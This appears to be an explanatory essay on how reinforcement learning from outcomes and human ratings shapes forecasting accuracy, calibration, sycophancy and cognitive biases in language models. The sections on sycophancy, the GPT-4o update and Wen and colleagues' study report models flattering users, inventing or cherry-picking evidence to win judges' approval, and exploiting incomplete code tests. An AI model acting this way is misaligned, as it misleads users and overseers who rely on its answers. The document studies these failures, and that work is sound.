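Training improved the accuracy and calibration of a fairly small model, which then outperformed o1, a leading reasoning model of the time. The market price, which pools the judgement of many human bettors, was still clearly better on both measures.

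*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's forecasts can drift towards 0 or 100 per cent after enough training on outcomes, and suggests stopping training early. A survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cautions that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. When an unlikely event does occur, the model is rewarded for whatever argument predicted it, however poor.

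### AI systems against human forecasters

In September 2026, an AI system won for the first time the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

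The article says that such forecasters run on general-purpose language models, but it doesn't describe any training that Liang gave the system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that developers usually add a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process. After surveying the makers of 39 forecasting bots, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much bigger difference when everyone uses a leading model. The win is therefore not evidence for any particular reward, though reinforcement learning probably helped shape the underlying model.

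The contest result is also weak evidence about bias. The contest gave the most points to entrants who were closest to the truth for longest, which favours those that can read widely and update often. A bot could win on those strengths and still give different probabilities for two wordings of the same question, which a tester could discover only by asking it both.

In two other comparisons, AI systems and strong human forecasters scored about the same. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It reported that on 99 questions in spring 2026, the bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier they had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer round, far too small to distinguish from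 chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The second comparison uses ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

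More importantly for bias, Dominus (2026) objects that forecasters see the market price on the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A system could score very well on these questions by copying it, and would then inherit any bias that the bettors shared.

### Slow outcomes, leaked answers and hidden errors

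A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a probability was right. For events with a true chance of 70 per cent, it takes about 54 outcomes before the average scoring advantage of stating 70 rather than 95 is twice its standard error. Separating 70 from 75 per cent by the same standard takes about 1,340 outcomes. Collecting them can be slow, since a question about next year's election takes a year to produce one.

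Trainers therefore rely on past events, whose outcomes may have leaked to the model. An outcome may appear in the model's pretraining data, or a search engine may misdate an article that reports it. Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. If a trainer uses only settled questions, "Will this minister resign before 2030?" can appear in a 2025 training set only if the minister has resigned. Training on leaked answers rewards a model for confidence it couldn't justify on an open question, so leakage can teach overconfidence as well as inflate test scores.

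Turtel and colleagues took several precautions. They dated every test forecast after the last training question was settled. They kept only test questions originally scheduled to close by the time they built the test set, and used another model to flag news that shouldn't have been available. They also showed the model each training question only once, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes themselves. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on questions that are still open and waits for the results. This prevents leakage but limits training to the pace of events. *FutureWorld* also lets the model search for its own evidence during training, which Turtel and colleagues did not.

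Good calibration on average can also hide large errors. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent to 50 claims about politics and 50 about the economy. If 45 of the political claims and 25 of the economic ones come true, then 70 of the 100 are true and the calibration error is zero. But the model was 20 points too cautious about politics and 20 points overconfident about the economy. A tester who looked only at calibration error would miss this. The model's average Brier score is worse, though, at 0.21 against 0.17 for a model that said 90 per cent for politics and 50 per cent for the economy. Training on the Brier score would tend to correct the error if the model can tell the two kinds of claim apart.

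Forecasting results vary by type of question. In the spring comparison, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. The differences may be larger on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and experts still thought the systems weaker than top superforecasters. Conditional questions matter most to someone choosing between policies, but they are hard to use in training because we observe only the result of the policy chosen.

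## Training on human ratings and the biases it passes on

Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as comments on a poem or advice about a quarrel with a sister, has no answer key, and no later event settles whether the response was good. Developers therefore rely on raters' preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, and the usual way of fitting it treats the biases raters share as part of what they want.

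### How ratings become rewards

The standard formula gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random. When the rewards differ by 1, they choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. Developers normally use one fixed β for all ratings and fit the reward model to the ratings. If β is 1 and a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference between their rewards is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

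Suppose a user believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters choose between an answer that corrects the user and one that agrees. Careful raters always choose the correction, but 60 per cent of the ratings come from people in a hurry.

| What hurried raters do | Share of ratings for the correction | Reward advantage of the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose at random | 70% | 0.85 |
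| Choose the answer that agrees with the user | 40% | −0.41 |

Random errors reduce the correction's average advantage but don't reverse it. Chance would put the wrong answer ahead about 5 per cent of the time with only ten ratings, and almost never with a thousand. If the hurried raters all favour the wrong answer, collecting more ratings only makes it more certain that the reward model will score that answer higher.

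A slight preference shared by raters can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time, which gives the longer answer a reward advantage of 0.2. If developers train a model with a penalty weight of b = 0.1 for diverging from the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that wrote the longer answer half the time before training would write it 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

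### Ratings that favour agreement

The best-studied bias of this kind is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

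To see whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or assertive, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

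When Sharma and colleagues selected answers that scored higher on the reward model for Claude 2, or trained a model to produce them, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

All five assistants had already learned from human feedback, so tests on them couldn't show where the sycophancy came from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of models from five families, from the pretrained model to the released one. The pretrained models seldom dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. Further training usually begins with supervised learning from example answers, before anyone compares answers, so human ratings may strengthen a behavior that started earlier.

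A model is sometimes right to give way to a user, because an objection, like the opinion of an informed majority, can be evidence. But evidence should move a confident judge less than an unsure one. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of, which is hard to defend as a sensible response to evidence.

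In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and point out that current research doesn't check whether people perceive the models' answers as sycophantic.

### When training makes agreement grow

Sharma and colleagues' mixed results leave open when training on a reward model will increase sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition from the formula for the optimal policy. They consider a question in which the user states a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/b). Agreement becomes more common if the average of this factor is higher among the agreeing answers than among the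 correcting ones.

When the penalty is strong (large b), comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. When it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half, and every correction earns 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers earn 0, but one in ten is charming enough to earn 2, so the agreeing answers average only 0.2.

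| Penalty weight b | Average factor for agreeing answers | Average factor for corrections | Share that agree after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 70% |

A developer who tested this model after light training would find it slightly less sycophantic than before and could easily conclude that more training was safe.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the rewards back to the raters. If the raters' choices fit the preference formula, the average reward is higher for agreeing answers only when the average log-odds of choosing them are positive. It isn't enough for a majority of raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak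 ones, and the reward model gives corrections a slightly higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model generate 128 answers, instructing it to side with the user in half and correct the user in the rest. The reward models scored the corrections higher on average for most questions, but they scored the agreeing answers higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

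They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This result is almost mathematically guaranteed if the rewards for the first set of answers predict those for the second well, so the test mainly shows that they did. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

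Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with b = 0.5, a penalty of about 0.43 would keep the share of agreeing answers at 50 per cent. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. The trainer also needs a reliable way to detect that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, which is difficult when an answer merely leaves a false belief unchallenged. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

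### Winning approval without being right

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to notice. A seven-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question about it, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one copy with a reward model built from judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They also trained a programming model.

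They then paid people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgments. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and didn't know which version had produced the output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
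| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After training, people approved of the outputs more, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the specific reward model, the judges made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

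Nobody set out to reward deception, which makes the result more troubling than those from experiments that instruct a model to mislead. But the judges had a difficult task. A 5,000-token passage takes most people more than ten minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model's argument, and they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before training. In programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which stood in for human approval. That part of the study therefore shows what happens when a model can exploit an incomplete check, not when it learns from ratings.

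A later experiment shows that RLHF doesn't always make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model using a newer reward model. Its accuracy and stated confidence on trivia questions stayed about the same. The researchers didn't test whether people found its errors harder to spot, so the two results can both be true.

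### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

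A moderate change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a correction 0.5 points more than a flattering answer, while users' ratings give the flattering answer 1 point more. If the main signal has a weight of 80 per cent and users' ratings 20 per cent, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. If users' ratings have a weight of 40 per cent instead, it scores 0.1 points lower. OpenAI hasn't given the actual weights in either of its accounts of the episode.

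Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. That response was poor evidence about sycophancy, because the trial measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The flattery that the new reward encouraged would tend to raise these measures too.

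OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

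In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would bring the reward somewhat closer to the consequences that Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from. A user who loses money on a business that the model praised may think less of the advice a year later. But users who never discover that an answer was wrong will remain satisfied with it.

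The episode shows how human approval can mislead training, but it is weak evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The new signal does fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a question also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT, because that person is likely to share any false belief in the question.

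### Giving biased ratings less weight

One possible repair is to keep human ratings but trust some of them less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* replaces the fixed β in the preference formula with a separate value for each rating. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

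Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. When fitting starts, each rating influences the reward in proportion to its β. If three suspect ratings oppose one sound rating, their combined influence would normally favour the bias by 3 to 1, but with these values it favours the sound answer by about 18 to 1.

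The main test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had one unbiased and one biased answer. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four and fitted reward models to those preferences. They then used the reward models to train Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Simulated ratings, biased to unbiased | Correct after standard RLHF | Correct with adjusted β |
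| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time. The middle column shows how strongly RLHF can amplify a shared bias. Training on ratings from simulated raters who were right a quarter of the time produced a model that was right less than 2 per cent of the time. When biased and unbiased ratings were equally common, they roughly cancelled out and the model changed much less.

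The adjusted method also improved a second model's score, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent, and Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness hardly changed. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on a small set of questions about eight biases, then tested it on anchoring questions from the larger collection. Its accuracy rose from 37.7 to 44.3 per cent. This is one of the few results that directly concern anchoring, but each question had only two options, so random guessing would have done better.

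The method depends on the judge's ability to recognise each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with standard RLHF. For the four on which the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. A trainer would therefore need to know which biases to look for and have some correct answers.

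A judge this good could replace the human ratings. In the main test, the simulated human ratings were designed to be wrong most of the time, while the judge picked out the biased answer 82 per cent of the time after those corrections, so all the useful information came from the judge. The method would be more useful where human ratings contain information the judge lacks, such as which of two honest replies a grieving person would find kinder. In such cases it is also harder to tell when a preference is a bias, and the paper acknowledges the danger of overruling what people say they want.

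### Correcting one flaw and making another worse

Many fixes target a single known flaw, such as the preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested how penalising length affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They trained the three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated the training four times for each penalty size.

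| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who relied on those would have missed these problems.

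Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that features of answers tend to go together, so penalizing one affects the others. If answers with caveats are longer, for example, a penalty on length also discourages caveats, and a reward model that gives confident language higher scores won't counteract that. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove all of it. Shorter answers may also leave a model less room to recall facts before it settles on an answer, which would lower accuracy even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores.

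In the training experiment, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, although a study of existing answers gave reason to expect an increase. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the question. A correlation like this doesn't guarantee that training a model to change one feature will also change the other.

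The usual tests of a repaired reward model can mislead because they typically score a fixed collection of answers, whereas training leads the model being trained to write new ones. If nearly all the answers in the collection contain caveats, testers learn little about how the reward model will score answers without any. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four repairs can look identical on a fixed collection and still turn out differently in training: one succeeds, one succeeds with a side effect, one shifts the problem to another feature and one overcorrects. Testers couldn't tell them apart even if they knew the true quality of every answer in the collection.

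One published method for removing reward models' preference for longer answers cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of answers. But when answers to the same question were compared after this correction, four of the five reward models preferred shorter answers on a general test, and all five preferred longer ones on a mathematics test. In one case, choosing the answer with the highest corrected reward lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

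Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers on such repairs, and none reported enough information to rule out substitution. They recommend using the repaired reward to train at least two different models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These checks would catch many failures, but only in the features measured.

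### What the reward model brings from pretraining

Even perfect ratings wouldn't fully determine the reward, because a reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen. Developers normally build it from a pretrained language model, which already assigns some answers a higher probability than others. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every word or word fragment it could process.

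Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than the Llama-based ones did, and words about personal achievement lower. The difference was moderate, and even the Llama-based models had, on average, more words about relationships than about achievement in their top ten.

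The two pretrained language models differed in the same way before they were made into reward models. To see whether ratings could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Gemma and one on Llama, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 preferences from another source largely removed it. But reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others after training on the same number, and a pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a large gap. That team's method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved its values too.

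These are differences in values, and no normative standard makes "love" a better answer than "freedom". The study also relied mostly on one-word answers and didn't test anchoring, framing or any other cognitive bias. But it does show one way such a bias could survive. If a pretrained model assigns higher probability to anchored estimates and the ratings seldom cover such cases, the reward model built from it may favour anchored estimates even if no rater did.

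Pretraining can therefore influence RLHF both through the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its reference model and through the reward. Dropping the penalty would remove only the first influence. Shapira and colleagues suggest replacing human raters with written rules or AI judges to avoid the raters' biases, but an AI judge is usually also a pretrained language model.

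## Bias tests on finished models

Researchers have learned a good deal by giving finished models the tests that psychologists devised for people. These tests cover anchoring, framing and sunk cost, which the training experiments mostly left out. But they give weaker evidence about the effects of reward, because a public chatbot has usually gone through pretraining, supervised tuning and several kinds of reward training, and any of these could have caused its biases.

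### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

A tester writes two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give an example for anchoring. The plain version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether it will be more than 74 per cent. The example comes from a collection by Malberg and colleagues, which has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. The score for each pair is:

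bias score = direction × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

The direction is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. If a model choosing from a scale of 11 options picks option 4 on average without the number and option 5.5 with it, its anchoring score is 0.15.

A tester needs both the sign and the size of the score. Suppose a change of wording moves a model's answer by 0.3 in the direction it moves people's answers in one scenario, and by 0.3 in the opposite direction in another. The average score is zero, even though the wording changed both answers. The average size is 0.3, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model errs the way people do.

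Chance also increases the average size. If the feature has no effect but the model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 options, ten answers to each version will still give an average size of about 0.05. A model with more variable answers can therefore look more biased than it is.

The feature must also be truly irrelevant. Someone who asks whether an allocation will exceed 74 per cent may be hinting that the figure is plausible, much as a seller does with an asking price, but a number chosen by rolling dice gives no information about the answer.

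### Where the biases come from

Instruction tuning is supervised training on example requests and responses. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak and colleagues, 2024) found that it often strengthened biases or produced ones that the pretrained model didn't show. By contrast, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2023) found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

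Itzhak and colleagues found changes in both directions when they compared two open models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion. Their tests included the certainty effect (overvaluing an outcome because it is certain) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic).

| Bias score | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
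| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

On two of the three tests, tuning moved the models in opposite directions. Either the networks or the tuning examples could have caused this, so Itzhak and colleagues tuned each network on its own examples and on the other network's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. For belief bias on valid arguments, OLMo tuned on T5's examples should move from −0.32 towards 0.50 if the examples were responsible, but stay closer to −0.32 if the network mattered more.

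Across all the biases, models built on the same pretrained network resembled each other more than models tuned on the same examples did. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned on two shared sets of examples supported this result. The random seed also shifted bias scores, slightly more than it shifted factual knowledge, so a finished model's score on any one bias depends partly on chance.

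Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main cause of these biases. That fits Silver and Sutton's concern about what models inherit from people, but five of the six pretrained scores in the table don't differ reliably from zero. To explain this, Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that tuning then brings out or modifies. A near-zero score could also mean that the pretrained model didn't properly follow the question, since a model that picks options at random scores zero on average.

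OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the swap between them shows that the pretrained network matters, but not that the human text does. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so their swap is better evidence about the text. But the swaps used supervised tuning, not reward. They suggest that reward training starts from tendencies that don't change easily when the examples do, but they don't show whether reward can change them.

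Some biases seem to come mainly from the tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. One may be omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. For example, someone might refuse a vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000, although it prevents a disease that would kill 10. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models have a stronger omission bias than people, and linked it to this tuning.

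Raters could easily teach this bias. If they dislike a chatbot that recommends a harmful act, they will reward it for advising against the act, even when doing nothing is worse. But chatbot tuning usually combines example answers with ratings, so comparing models before and after tuning can't separate their effects. Whether the bias is an error is also disputed. Refusing the vaccine is an error if only the number of deaths matters, but some moral philosophers hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

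### Reasoning models and ordinary models

If reward for correct answers reduced cognitive biases in general, reasoning models should show less bias than ordinary ones. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan compared them on 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions from Malberg and colleagues' collection. There were five scenarios for each of six biases:

- anchoring
- framing
- loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains
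- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing project, which is closely related to sunk cost
- availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind
- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes.

Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen answered each version of each scenario ten times. Kraishan also varied how long the reasoning models could think, which brought the total to 12,350 calls. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Kraishan compared answers with and without thinking. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model, so Kraishan compared them with non-reasoning models from the same families.

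In all four families, the average size of the bias was slightly larger for the reasoning model. The overall difference was 0.031, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could easily be due to chance. But even the most favourable end of the interval would be a reduction of only about 4 per cent, because the ordinary DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen models had average sizes between 0.24 and 0.29. These figures are averages over six biases, so a reduction in one bias could offset an increase in another.

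Longer thinking didn't reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model, but the amount of thinking varied much less than the requested limits. When Kraishan raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude's average use rose only from 437 to 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit.

Kraishan got slightly better results by telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Average anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the overall reduction was only 0.015, from an average of 0.163. Five scenarios are also too few to rule out chance. If the instruction had no effect, all five would still move in the same direction, up or down, one time in 16.

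These comparisons test deliberation more than reinforcement learning. Turning thinking on or off in Claude or GPT-5.1 leaves the network unchanged, so any reward it received in training has already influenced both settings. The difference in anchoring between the settings would be zero if reward had completely removed the bias, but it could also be zero if reward had no effect. The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs compare different networks, but these differ in more than their rewards.

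All seven finished models still anchored, including DeepSeek-R1 after extensive reward training. This counts against the strong form of the claim. Whether it also counts against the middle form depends on whether anchoring reduced the models' reward, which Kraishan's tests can't show.

### Biases that run backwards

Anchoring was the only bias for which the models clearly moved in the same direction as people. A negative score in the table means they moved in the opposite direction.

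| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

In a typical framing experiment, people prefer a guaranteed outcome when a tester describes the options as gains, and take more risks when the tester describes the same options as losses. A model with a reversed framing effect does the opposite, so it avoids the human error, but the wording still affects its decisions.

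Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion had negative averages in all seven models, but Kraishan treats only the framing reversal as reliable. Thousands of calls can establish how these models respond to five particular scenarios, but they don't increase the number of scenarios. With five scenarios, an average must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5 per cent test, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Kraishan also corrected for testing six biases at once, which raised the threshold further.

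Kraishan suggests that preference tuning may have pushed the models past neutrality. For loss aversion, another suggestion is that the models learned to maximise expected value, which would produce the same reversal on these questions. This second explanation raises a problem with the test, because an agent that maximised expected value would score zero if the two versions of each question differed only in something irrelevant. If such an agent should answer the two versions differently, a large negative score may reflect sound choices instead of a reversed bias.

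The framing result seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Knipper and colleagues (2025) that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than others. They tested a wide range of models for eight biases, and Kraishan reports that the models' answers matched the human bias in 18 to 57 per cent of cases.

Both findings can be true. A test that counts human-like answers can't distinguish a model that ignores the wording from one that moves against the human pattern, because neither gives many human-like answers. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and its average framing score in Kraishan's was negative. But the studies used different scenarios and scoring methods, so we can't be certain that the apparent resistance in one was the reversal seen in the other.

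### A model trained for calibrated decisions

The San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. Jev looks like a more direct test of the claim because TypeSafe says it used reinforcement learning to make the model's probabilities honest. A program sends Jev a situation and a question, and Jev returns a choice or score with a probability for each option, rather than written text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.

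Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, contrasts TypeSafe's method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, with RLHF and training on verifiable rewards. He founded the company after helping to develop RLHF at OpenAI. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), an account of a talk he gave before the launch, describes his aim as getting better decisions from what a model learned in pretraining. According to AI Engineer's profile of the company, the training aims to produce calibrated probabilities.

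None of these documents gives the reward formula. The Brier score would suit the stated aim, but TypeSafe may use something else. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an independent audit, the architecture, training data and reward are not public. So nobody outside the company can work out how much a given bias would have reduced Jev's reward, and tests of the finished model can't show which biases its training removed.

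Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev for *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* They began with cognitive reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but the answer is 5p. Jev answered nine such problems correctly in all 500 attempts at each.

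### One problem always right, another always wrong

The next test was for the conjunction fallacy. Jev had to choose which was more likely, that a person had a certain job or that the person had the job and also belonged to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version with the same logical structure. On the adapted version, it gave the impossible answer a probability of about 97 per cent.

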